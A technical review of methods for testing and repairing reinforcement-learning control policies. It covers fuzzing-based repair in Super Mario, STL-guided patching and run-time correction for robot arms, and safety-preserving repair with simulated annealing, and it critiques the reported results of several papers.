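A safety test replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then lets the policy control Mario for a fixed number of steps. The policy fails if Mario loses a life during those steps. Tappler and colleagues choose the number of steps so that the test ends before the next boundary state. They also replace each of the policy's actions with a random one with probability 0.01. Over forty steps, this gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one random action, so a policy that barely clears every pit will sometimes fail.

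The tests start close to danger, so they find failures that ordinary play might reach only rarely. In the 2022 experiments, after full training, a policy with many available moves failed about 38 per cent of the tests, and one limited to two moves failed 10 per cent. Starting a few steps before or after the boundary states exposed further failures. Policies with higher reward usually failed fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure rate across policies and stages of training, but reward could not replace the tests.

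A policy passes if Mario merely stays alive until the test ends, even if he spends the whole test running against a pipe.

### The repair, step by step

The original policy is a deep Q-network. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. During training, it draws random batches of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

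For the repair, Tappler and colleagues use a variant called deep Q-learning from demonstrations. It adds a second buffer for demonstrations and a term in the training loss that favours the demonstrated action. In its usual form this term is

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_demo),

where m(a) is zero for the demonstrated action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the policy values running at 5.2 and jumping at 5.0, the demonstration jumped, and the margin is 0.8. Then J_E = 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0, and it falls to zero only when jumping leads by at least 0.8.

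The repair then goes as follows:

1. Collect the states where the policy failed its tests. From all the demonstrations, keep only the steps that lie within a distance Δ of one of them. In Mario, distance means horizontal distance, and Δ is roughly how far Mario travels during one test.
2. Fill the ordinary replay buffer by running the original policy.
3. Update the network 200,000 times on batches of 32 experiences from the two buffers. The share of demonstrations rises steadily from nothing to a half.
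4. Let the policy play 5,000 more episodes and learn from them, with demonstrations still making up half of each batch.
5. Run the safety tests again. If the policy still fails some, add the new failing states to the old ones and repeat.

The distance limit keeps the corrections close to the failures, so no demonstration teaches the policy to replace a good route it may already have elsewhere. Horizontal distance is a rough measure, though, because a run along a high platform counts as close to the pit underneath.

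The repair gradually mixes demonstrations in with the policy's own runs, which serve as rehearsal. Standard learning from demonstrations would pre-train on the demonstrations alone, and such a sudden change of data can make a network lose what it had learned. Tappler and colleagues also cut the weight of J_E to a tenth of its usual value during the repair, to change the policy carefully.

This protection is limited because J_E applies only to demonstrations. The old runs help keep the value estimates accurate, but unlike Zhou and colleagues' squared difference, no term rewards the policy for repeating its old actions. The old runs also leave the buffer early in training. The buffer holds 20,000 steps and discards the oldest first, so if an episode lasts 200 steps, new experience replaces all the old runs within the first 100 of the 5,000 episodes. After that, the policy keeps its original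 behaviour only to the extent that this behaviour still earns reward.

The last step pools old and new failures to stop a later round from undoing an earlier one.

### Repair against more training

A policy might become safer simply because it trained for longer. Tappler and colleagues therefore compared repair with extended training, in which the same policy carries on with ordinary reinforcement learning. They matched the number of game episodes:

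| | Original training | Fuzzing | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 15,000 | 5,000 | two rounds of 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Extended training | 15,000 | none | 15,000 | 30,000 |

They ran each setting five times, starting from one base policy per level. The spread between runs therefore shows how much chance affects the repair of that policy, not how well the method would work on others. The budget excludes the 200,000 extra updates in each repair round, which use computing time but no game episodes.

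In level 3, which is full of pits, the base policy was poor, and extended training improved neither its reward nor its safety. The first round of repair brought test failures close to zero, but reward stayed low because the agent was dying at a point that none of the 31 tests covered. Before the second round, Tappler and colleagues located this point from the length of the episodes and added demonstrations from around it. They also changed the settings, restoring J_E to full weight and raising the number of pre-training updates to 500,000. After the second round, reward was higher than for policies trained from scratch on demonstrations, and test failures stayed rare.

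The base policy for level 4 already earned a high reward, so only its safety needed repair. Here the first round made safety worse. It fixed most of the original failures, but it also changed the policy considerably, and the policy began to fail tests it had passed before. Its reward also became unstable. After the second round, only one of the 16 tests still failed, in three of the five runs. Extended training also made the policy less safe in this level, even though every death reduces the reward.

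The third test was a small grid of three rooms with fields of lava. Tappler and colleagues report in the text that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062 (p < 0.01). But the axis of their bar chart of the same results ends near 0.03, too low for a bar of 0.16. The 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016, which would fit the chart. They also call a standard deviation of 0.013 after extended training "exceptionally high", which makes sense beside a failure rate of 0.016 but not beside 0.16. If 0.016 is right, repair removed about 61 per cent of the failures instead of 96 per cent. The repaired policy also reached the goal in fewer steps.

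These results are good evidence that more of the same training would not have fixed the policies. They are weaker evidence for the repair procedure itself, because only the repaired policies were trained with successful runs. Continuing to train a policy with all the demonstrations, including those far from any failure, would show how much the selection by distance contributes.

### Earlier repairs, and one with a guarantee

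Tappler and colleagues (2024) write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to discuss policy repair for deep reinforcement learning. That claim is too broad. Zhou and colleagues had repaired a neural network trained by reinforcement learning four years earlier. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, used the failures their fuzzer found to retrain policies. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, cites a 2017 paper by Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella on the verification and repair of control policies. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, mention another approach, in which researchers ran repeated simulations to estimate how often a policy broke its specification and used the results to improve it. The use of fuzzing to generate the successful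 runs for a repair may well be new.

A more recent method guarantees that the policy stops making the particular mistakes that testing found. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, repair policies made of decision trees instead of neural networks. Each state leads to one leaf in every tree, each leaf holds a value for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Fuzzing finds unsafe runs. A separate analysis then picks out the faults, which are the decisions that took the system from a state where it could still stay safe to one where it might not. For the recorded faults (sᵢ, aᵢ), the repair finds new leaf values v′ that

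minimise ‖v′ − v‖₁ subject to total′(sᵢ, aᵢ) < max over a ≠ aᵢ of total′(sᵢ, a).

The repair changes the leaf values as little as possible so that the policy chooses a different action in each faulty state. If no such values exist, it adds trees. The new action may also be a fault, but the procedure keeps all earlier faults on its list, so the policy cannot return to an action already ruled out in that state. Across 13 planning domains, with few exceptions, the repaired policy was safe from more start states than before and reached the goal from at least as many.

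The guarantee depends on the trees because the repair can change one decision by editing only one leaf in each tree, whereas in a neural network any weight may affect the decision. These edits also affect other states that share those leaves, which can fix similar faults or, presumably, create new ones.

### Learning from crashes alone

Many fuzzers supply failures but no successes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such failures are for repair. They compared five fuzzing methods with random testing in three simulators: MountainCar, the two-legged robot BipedalWalker and the driving simulator CARLA. Each test was a start configuration, such as a stretch of terrain, rather than a sequence of actions. To exclude impossible tests, they counted a crash only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same configuration.

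They tried repair only on BipedalWalker, with a policy that fell in 1.6 per cent of 1,000 random tests. They ran each fuzzer for 12 hours, then retrained the policy offline on 10,000 steps from that fuzzer's crashes and 90,000 ordinary steps. Each crash step was sampled ten times as often as an ordinary one, so crash steps made up just over half of the steps sampled in training. Finally, they ran all the fuzzers on each repaired policy.

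| Crashes used for repair | Change in crashes found by the same fuzzer | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz | Failures in 1,000 random tests (16 before) | New failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% | 16 | 14 |
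| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% | 19 | 15 |

When each repair is judged by the fuzzer that supplied its crashes, the repair with QDFuzz looks best. QDFuzz searches for crashes that differ in behaviour, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this variety makes them more instructive. In their cross-tests, however, QDFuzz found fewer crashes after almost every repair, and four of the other five repairs reduced its count by more than the repair with its own crashes did. The 42 per cent therefore probably reflects how QDFuzz works as a test more than its value as a source of training data. The policy repaired with QDFuzz performed worse than before the repair under both random testing and MDPFuzz.

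Only the repair with crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short runs that resemble earlier ones, reduced the count for all six testing methods. The text gives its gains as 17.5 to 79.5 per cent, but the results table includes gains as small as 2.0 per cent. The text also lists G-Model among the methods whose crashes may harm overall performance. In the table, however, the failure rate in random tests fell after repair with crashes from G-Model and rose after repair with those from QDFuzz.

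The last two columns are the most worrying because they show that, after every repair, more than two thirds of the remaining failures were in tests that the original policy had passed. With SeqDivFuzz, 14 of the 16 failures were new, even though the total hadn't changed. Some of this turnover may be noise if the simulator doesn't repeat exactly, and a difference of three failures in 1,000 means little. Still, a repair can clearly do a lot of damage that the overall failure rate doesn't show, as happened when Lu and colleagues' care robot improved in the kitchen but got worse in the living room.

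An earlier study by CureFuzz's developers, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger gain. After they repaired a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance, CureFuzz found 73 per cent fewer crashes. They used the same fuzzer before and after the repair, so the result could hide the kind of damage that Kang and colleagues found. But they also inspected the crashes by hand and worked out the best action for each, whereas Kang and colleagues trained their policy on failures without examples of what would have worked. This difference may partly explain why CureFuzz's crashes helped in one study and not in the other, though the studies also differ in task and training method.

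### How far fuzzers beat simpler search

A fuzzer justifies its added complexity only if it finds failures that simpler methods miss. MDPFuzz mutates start states and keeps those that lower the policy's reward. Its original version also keeps those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states, which it detects with a statistical model of the sequences seen so far. Pang and colleagues reported that this model helped to find more failures.

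Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored the final states of its runs instead of the start states. After fixing the bugs, they found more failures without the statistical model than with it in three of the four original tasks. They then reimplemented the method and ran it on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each. The fuzzer without the model always found at least as many failures as the full version, and 175 per cent more in aircraft collision avoidance. In most tasks, the full version also spent more time on its statistical model than on testing.

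Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, a lunar lander, all three methods did equally well. The lander's policy was the hardest to test because it failed from only about 0.5 per cent of start states. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran four million evenly spaced tests on it and found that its failures were clustered, so mutating known failures should have found more failures than random testing. They don't know why it didn't. This matters for repair because a policy also fails rarely after a round or two of repair.

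Kang and colleagues compared an updated version of MDPFuzz with other methods, giving each the same amount of time rather than the same number of tests. MDPFuzz found 2 per cent more crashes than random testing in MountainCar, 49 per cent more in BipedalWalker and 85 per cent more in CARLA, where results varied widely between runs. Several of the more elaborate fuzzers did worse than random testing in the two simpler environments because they ran far fewer tests. Different methods also rarely found crashes from the same starting points, so testing a policy with one fuzzer covers only a small part of the possible tests.

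### Passing the tests and failing elsewhere

Level 3 of Super Mario shows how a repaired policy can pass nearly all its tests and still fail. The tests start from points on the reference run, but the policy takes its own route to each obstacle, and a repair changes that route again. The repaired policy may then reach places where the search never had to backtrack and where there is no test.

The retest is also too easy. Tappler and colleagues choose their demonstrations from around the states where the policy failed, and then test the repaired policy from those same states. The policy has already trained near those states, so a pass is weak evidence that it can avoid other dangers. A second reference run, found by trying the actions in a different order, would give boundary states that the repair did not use.

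Even careful selection of training data can't confine a change in a neural network to one part of the state space. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, met this problem when they trained policies partly from start states where testing had found poor performance. The policy could forget how to do the task from its normal start if they used such states too often, or overfit to them if there were only a few. They therefore lowered the share of such states whenever the rewards began to fluctuate. This clearly reduced poor states in two of six simulated domains, reduced them slightly in two others, and gave mixed results in the remaining two.

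More testing helps, but a fuzzer may stop finding failures only because it ran out of time. When the fuzzer stops finding failures, Cascioli and colleagues try a formal proof. Their verifiers often ran out of time too, but in some cases they proved the repaired policy safe.

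## Replacing bad actions found by an STL score

Tappler and colleagues' demonstrations come from a search that does not use the policy, so they may be very different from what the policy would do. An alternative is to take a failed run of the policy and replace only the actions that caused the failure. Two methods do this for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery such as a car or a robot arm. Both measure behaviour by its STL robustness. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) searches for better actions offline and retrains the policy on the corrected runs. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) corrects actions one at a time while the system is running and leaves the policy unchanged. Jiayang Song and Lei Ma worked on both methods.

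### AutoRepair: patching failed runs and retraining

AutoRepair finds failures by simulation. For each policy, Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random inputs, such as different accelerations of the car ahead, and computed the robustness of each. Every run with negative robustness then goes through four steps:

1. Find the violation episode, the stretch of time in which the rule is broken.
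2. Search for a patch, a sequence of replacement commands. It must start no later than the episode starts and end no later than the episode ends, because later commands can't undo the violation.
3. Simulate the run again. The policy is in control until the patch begins, and takes over again when it ends. If the new run contains another violation, go back to step 1.
4. Add the states and commands of the corrected run to the training data.

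Finally, AutoRepair retrains the policy on these data with the original training settings. For example, if a car brakes too late to keep its distance, the patch makes it brake earlier, and the policy learns from that change.

Six numbers define a patch: its start, its end and four command values joined by straight lines. A genetic algorithm evolves 40 patches at a time for 10 generations, simulating the system to score them. It seeks high robustness and small changes to the commands. These goals conflict, so the algorithm returns a set of patches that balance them differently. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among the patches that satisfy the rule: taking the one with the smallest robustness, the one that changes the commands least, or a random one.

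AutoRepair was tested on two small neural networks for each of three simulated systems. These policies were trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but AutoRepair only needs a network that it can retrain. The cruise-control rule requires the car to keep a safe distance and stay within a set speed for 50 seconds. The fuel rule requires the air-to-fuel ratio to stay within 15 per cent of a reference value for 30 seconds, and the water-tank rule limits the error in the water level during three one-second intervals. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test runs that satisfied the rule.

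| Policy | Original | Smallest robustness | Smallest change | Random | Seconds to correct one failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 394 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 | 559 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 481 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 | 632 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 | 172 |
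| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 263 |

Each way of choosing patches improved four of the six policies and made the other two worse. The first cruise-control policy had the worst result, going from 26 to 240 unsafe runs in 1,000. Lyu and colleagues say the quality of the retraining is one possible cause. The simulator had confirmed that the corrected runs were safe, so the damage probably arose when the network learned from them. A patch sets commands by time, but the policy has to choose them by state, and patches from different runs may call for different commands in similar states.

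No choice was best for every policy, but in all six cases the choice that did best on the 10,000 retraining runs also did best on the test runs. An engineer could therefore try all three and keep the policy that is safest on the retraining runs, which here would have raised the test results by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues also checked what else changed after repair with the smallest-robustness patches. The second cruise-control policy became much safer with almost no loss of speed or distance travelled, but the second fuel policy followed the reference ratio less closely.

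Simulating so many candidate patches is slow. Correcting all 1,800 failing runs of the second cruise-control policy took about 280 hours of computing. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues describe a later method in *Summary of Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It searches directly for new values for the network's faulty weights, using both passing and failing tests.

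### MORTAR: predicting the score of an action

Lyu and colleagues chose offline repair because they believed that banning a single action at run time would not prevent a violation. Kresse and colleagues also think that blocking only the last action before a violation is not enough. To address this problem, MORTAR evaluates each action by how the whole run is likely to end.

The method uses a small neural network, M, to estimate the robustness of a run from the current state and the proposed action. Wang and colleagues call this robustness the run's STL score. To train M, they ran each policy 5,000 times in simulation, with 300 steps per run. A well-trained policy rarely fails, so they added random noise to its actions to get enough failures. In one task, the noise cut the success rate from 99 to 59 per cent. They then labelled every state and action in a run with that run's final score.

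This labelling is crude because if noise ruins a run at step 250, all the sensible actions before it get a negative label too. Such errors should partly average out over many runs. But the average then reflects the outcomes of following a noisy version of the policy, so the predictor may be too pessimistic about the policy without noise.

In operation, MORTAR flags an action as unsafe if M(s, a) < 0. It then corrects the action with the basic iterative method, a technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network:

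1. Change the action by a small step in the direction that moves the predicted score towards a target. The target is two standard deviations above the average score in the training data, because actions chosen for the highest possible score might neglect the task.
2. Stop when the predicted score lies between zero and the target, or after three steps.
3. Multiply the total change by a factor α, to avoid sudden movements.
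4. Limit the result to the range of actions that were common in the training data.

Suppose a robot arm is balancing a ball on a tray, the target score is 0.15 and α is 0.5. The policy proposes the action (0.40, −0.20), and the predictor scores it −0.03, so MORTAR flags it. The predictor's gradient shows that the score would rise if the first number increased and the second decreased. A step of 0.1 in each gives (0.50, −0.30), which scores −0.01. A second step gives (0.60, −0.40), which scores 0.02, and the search stops. The total change is (0.20, −0.20). MORTAR halves it, so the arm carries out (0.50, −0.30).

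But the predictor scored that action at −0.01. The published procedure doesn't check the action again after scaling it, so MORTAR may carry out an action that is still predicted to be unsafe. It also carries out whatever action it has after three steps, even if the score is still negative. At the next time step, it scores the policy's new action and can make further corrections.

### What MORTAR gained

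Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on five tasks with a simulated Franka robot arm. They used two policies per task, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the related trust region policy optimization (TRPO). They also tried a stricter requirement for three of the tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after correction, and distances in metres.

| Task | Requirement | PPO | TRPO | Strict distance | PPO, strict | TRPO, strict |
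|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | ◇(distance to target ≤ 0.24) | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0.06 | 66 → 69 | 71 → 73 |
| Stack a cube | ◇(distance to target ≤ 0.024, and cube on top) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0.012 | 86 → 92 | 80 → 83 |
| Put a peg in a hole | □[4,5](distance to hole ≤ 0.12) | 82 → 86 | 92 → 98 | – | – | – |
| Balance a ball | □[1,5](distance to tray centre ≤ 0.25) | 98 → 99 | 100 → 93 | 0.1 | 21 → 29 | 99 → 99 |
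| Catch a ball | ◇(distance to tool ≤ 0.1) | 100 → 100 | 97 → 99 | – | – | – |

These requirements describe the goal of each task, so an "unsafe" action here is one likely to make the arm fail. The experiment therefore can't show whether MORTAR reduces task performance when it improves safety.

Where success rates rose, the gains were between 1 and 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues averaged over three random seeds but don't report the spread, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. They write that MORTAR had the highest success rate in every task under the standard requirements, but their main results show a fall from 100 to 93 per cent for the TRPO policy in ball balancing. A second set of results in the paper gives 100 per cent for that case.

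The PPO policy still failed in 71 per cent of runs on the strict version of ball balancing. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues trained the predictor on scores for the standard requirement. A run in which the ball strays 0.2 metres from the centre scores 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 under the standard requirement but 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 under the strict one. With the threshold at zero, even a perfect predictor would not flag this run. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would have matched the strict requirement without retraining.

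MORTAR added about 1.3 milliseconds to each step, bringing the average to 8.8 milliseconds. This is fast enough for an arm that needs 60 commands a second, which allows 16.7 milliseconds for each. Wang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose optimisers in place of the basic iterative method. These took 18 and 28 milliseconds on average when allowed 100 iterations.

### When the predictor is wrong

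The predictors classified between 83 and 94 per cent of the test data correctly, but those data came from noisy policies that failed often. Suppose a good policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in every 1,000, and the predictor misjudges a tenth of the safe actions and a tenth of the unsafe ones. The predictor then flags 18 unsafe actions and 98 safe ones, so more than four in five corrections are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues worry more about unsafe actions that the predictor classifies as safe.

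Correction can also pick actions that the predictor wrongly scores well. The basic iterative method was designed to find inputs that change a network's output, whether or not the new output is right, so an action may score well without being any safer. This may have happened in the peg task with the PPO policy, where Nelder–Mead, a general-purpose optimiser, lowered the success rate from 82 to 74 per cent with three iterations and to 68 per cent with 100. Searching longer for a high predicted score made the real outcome worse, though this didn't happen with the TRPO policy.

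AutoRepair avoids this problem because the simulator tests each patch before the policy learns from it. Its weak point is retraining, which can damage the policy. MORTAR can't damage the policy, and an engineer who finds that it does harm can switch it off. It also works when the policy's internals can't be inspected or changed. Regulators often have to judge robots with policies like this, and *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) scores them against STL requirements using only records of their behaviour.

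But the original defect remains, and the predictor is specific to one policy and one task. If the supplier updates the sealed program, the engineer has to collect new runs and train a new predictor.

### Run-time correction in 2026

More recent methods predict the states an action will lead to and compute the robustness from those, so a new rule doesn't require a new predictor. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) applies this to diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions. At each step, the method nudges the actions in the direction that raises the predicted robustness. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a can without tilting it by more than 5 degrees. Out of 50 runs, the share that broke this rule fell from 84 to 4 per cent, and the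 arm still completed the task every time. The method needs access to the refinement steps, so it doesn't work on a policy whose internal steps are inaccessible.

In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the actions after the policy produces them. They tested three rules that the robot received only at run time, such as keeping its gripper open while closing a drawer. They counted a run as a success only if the robot completed its task and obeyed the rule. Correction raised the average success rate from 14 to 92.7 per cent.

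They also explain that this approach fails if, for example, a rule requires only that a light eventually be on. Robustness is then −1 for every run in which the light stays off, whether the arm barely missed the switch or moved away from it, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for a correction. For such goals, they trained a network to predict which outcome a movement usually leads to.

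Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, account for prediction errors explicitly. Their policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter, and a simple linear model predicts the airspeed. Using a technique called conformal prediction, they measure the model's errors on separate data and find a bound q that 70 per cent of the errors stay within. At run time, they assume that the true airspeed may lie anywhere within q of the prediction, and choose a throttle setting that satisfies the rule for every airspeed in that range, if such a setting exists.

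In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2 per cent of its target for the last five seconds, despite sensor noise, delays and altered aerodynamics. The policy met this requirement in 12 of 20 runs without correction and in 19 with it. However, correction slowed the aircraft's response. Under normal conditions, it took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed instead of 2.3.

The bound is too weak to support the strong probabilistic guarantee that Beirami and Islam claim. It covers only 70 per cent of single-step predictions, and the method looks six steps ahead. If the errors were independent, all six predictions would stay within the bound only about 12 per cent of the time (0.7⁶). Beirami and Islam also measured the errors under normal conditions, and the altered aerodynamics in the hardest test may well have made them larger.

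## Protecting start states that already succeed

The repairs in the last two sections often broke behaviour that had worked before. In their 2023 preprint, Lu and colleagues present a method that repairs as many failing start states as it can without losing any start state that a verifier has proved safe. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with five others.

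### How fixing one start state breaks another

Suppose a delivery cart brakes with a force of w·v + b, where v is its speed and w and b are the policy's only weights. From start state A, the cart moves at speed 1 towards a nearby wall and must brake with a force of at least 0.6. From start state B, it moves at speed 2 with plenty of room to stop, but its load slides off if the force exceeds 0.9.

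| w | b | Force from A (at least 0.6) | Force from B (at most 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (original) | 0 (original) | 0.40, fails | 0.80, succeeds |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60, succeeds | 1.20, fails |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60, succeeds | 1.00, fails |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65, succeeds | 0.85, succeeds |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65, succeeds | 0.75, succeeds |

Raising either weight far enough to fix A breaks B. The cart succeeds from both only if b rises and w falls. If the policy had no b, no repair would work, because the cart would succeed from A only with w at least 0.6 and from B only with w at most 0.45.

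A neural network has many more weights, so a solution is more likely to exist, but training on A alone does not favor it. *AeroRSI* (2026), which repairs drone flight policies, describes the same problem. A policy trained only on repairs tends to copy their typical actions, such as frequent turns, during the rest of the flight. The circuit patch of Kresse and colleagues avoids such side effects on the policy's output because its correction is zero outside the repaired cells.

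### Repair with Preservation

Lu and colleagues call their problem Repair with Preservation. Write S⁺(π) for the start states from which policy π satisfies the specification and S⁻(π) for the rest. The problem is to find a policy π′ that

maximises the volume of { s₀ in S⁻(π) : rob(s₀, π′) ≥ 0 } subject to S⁺(π) ⊆ S⁺(π′).

Unlike the usual formulation, this one always has a solution, because the original policy satisfies the constraint.

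Since there are infinitely many start states, Lu and colleagues divide them into regions and solve a modified problem:

- maximise the number of failing regions in which every sampled start state now succeeds;
- subject to the condition that every region that passed the verifier before the repair still passes it afterwards.

The constraint requires a proof, while the objective only requires successful samples. If the objective also required a proof, many good repairs would not count because the verifier is conservative. But some regions have no proof and no failed samples, so the method neither protects nor repairs them.

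In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) repaired a policy at one counterexample without making it unsafe on a separate set of states. Lu and colleagues cite this paper but write in their preprint, not quite correctly, that the repair literature had yet to discuss preserving correct behaviour. The *Safe-by-Repair* method needs a two-level lattice network, which takes maxima and minima of linear functions, whereas Lu and colleagues' method works on ordinary networks and many failing regions.

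### The algorithm

The method is called Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair, or ISAR. Simulated annealing is a random search that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it escape from solutions that no small change would improve. ISAR works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on every region. Then simulate the policy from 100 random start states in each region and record the robustness.
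2. Put the verified regions on a protected list and the regions with at least one failure on a repair list. Sort the repair list by average robustness, highest first, because those regions are probably the easiest to fix.
3. Take the first region on the repair list. Add a little random noise to every weight in the network to get a candidate policy.
4. Simulate the candidate from the region's failing samples and from all the protected samples, and compute a score called the energy.
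5. Accept the candidate if its energy is higher than the current policy's. If it is lower, accept it with a certain probability. In both cases, reject it if any protected sample now fails.
6. After 100 candidates, test all the regions on the repair list again. Move those with no remaining failures to the protected list, sort the rest and return to step 3.
7. When the repair list is empty or progress has stalled, run the verifier on every region again.

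The energy has two parts:

energy = average robustness of the failing samples + λ · average log(robustness) of the protected samples.

The second part is a logarithmic barrier. It falls steeply as robustness approaches zero, so the energy drops when a protected start state comes close to failing. The weight λ scales this drop.

In the cart example, with λ = 1, the original policy has robustness −0.20 from A and 0.10 from B, so its energy is −0.20 + log 0.10 = −2.50. The weights (0.2, 0.45) repair A, raising its robustness to 0.05, but lower B's to 0.05, so the energy falls to 0.05 + log 0.05 = −2.95. The weights (0.1, 0.55) also raise A's robustness to 0.05 but increase B's to 0.15, so the energy rises to 0.05 + log 0.15 = −1.85.

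The barrier alone would not stop protected samples from failing. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so Lu and colleagues substitute a fixed low value, such as −1,000. In the underwater study, the barrier initially averages over 14,100 protected samples, so one failure lowers the energy by only about 0.07. A slightly larger gain in the first part of the energy would outweigh it. The separate check in step 5 rules out this trade.

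An engineer who changes the units of distance also has to adjust λ, because measuring in centimetres instead of metres makes the first part of the energy a hundred times larger but only adds a constant to the logarithms.

The probability of accepting a worse candidate should be exp(Δ/τ), where Δ is the change in energy and τ is a temperature that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5 per cent after each candidate. A candidate that lowers the energy by 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 0.15 per cent chance after 50 candidates. Both versions of the paper print exp(−Δ/τ), which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1 whenever Δ is negative.

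ISAR runs the verifier only at the beginning and the end, because each region takes minutes to verify. During the search, it checks 100 samples from each protected region instead. A region could pass all of these checks and still fail the final verification, so the guarantee comes only from the final verification. If a region did fail, Lu and colleagues would take more samples or increase λ, but they never had to.

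### The underwater vehicle and the mountain car

Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on two policies trained by reinforcement learning. One steers the pipe-scanning underwater vehicle, which starts 12 to 22 metres from the pipe at a heading between 10 and 30 degrees and must stay within the permitted distances of it. The other drives the same kind of hill-climbing car that Zhou and colleagues used, but with a different rule. The car only has to reach the top within 110 time steps, ◇[0,110](position ≥ 0.45), at any speed. It often has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum.

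The table gives the preprint's results, including those for a version of ISAR without the barrier or the check on protected samples. A region is "lost" if it passed the verifier before the repair but not afterwards. The last column shows the lowest robustness among each region's samples, averaged over all regions.

| | Verified regions | No failure found, but no proof | Failing regions | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired | Average lowest robustness |
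|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – | 1.49 |
| Without safeguards | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 | 4.27 |
| ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 | 4.51 |
| Mountain car, before | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – | −0.12 |
| Without safeguards | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 | −0.05 |
| ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 | −0.03 |

ISAR repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5 per cent for the mountain car. The journal abstract lists the two systems in the opposite order, which wrongly suggests that the mountain car had the higher figure.

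The evidence for these repairs is stronger for the mountain car, where at least 102 of the 123 repaired regions passed the verifier. For the underwater vehicle, the number of verified regions rose by only 32, so at least 698 of the 730 repaired regions have no proof. ISAR counts them as repaired because all their samples succeed, but these include the samples it used to choose the new weights, so fresh samples would be a fairer test.

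ISAR also seems to have broken mountain-car regions it wasn't protecting. Repairing 123 of the 523 failing regions should leave 400, but the table lists 410 as still failing. None of the verified regions was lost, so unless one of the counts is a misprint, the extra ten must be among the 11 regions that had no failed samples but weren't verified.

A region that can no longer be verified does not always start to fail. Repairing the underwater policy without safeguards lost nine verified regions, but the number of failing regions fell by 730, the same number that were repaired, so sampling found no new failures. For the mountain car, the same calculation gives 29 newly failing regions, which equals the number of verified regions lost in the repair.

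Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the random search with gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the direction that raises the energy fastest. It repaired nothing in either system, because every step size they tried made at least one protected start state fail. Rejecting such a step leaves the weights unchanged, so the next gradient points the same way, whereas simulated annealing tries a new random direction each time.

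### Comparison with five other methods

In the journal version, Lu and colleagues compared ISAR with five other methods. Two of them retrain the policy on rewards based on STL robustness. STLGym computes the reward from a record of past states, while F-MDP adds to the state a flag that summarises what has happened so far. They ran each with the reinforcement-learning algorithms A2C, PPO and SAC. Two more methods learn from the actions of a model-predictive controller. Mixed-integer repair changes only the network's last layer, while minimally deviating repair, the method of Zhou and colleagues, changes all the layers. The last method, tube model predictive shielding, adds a safety controller and leaves the network unchanged.

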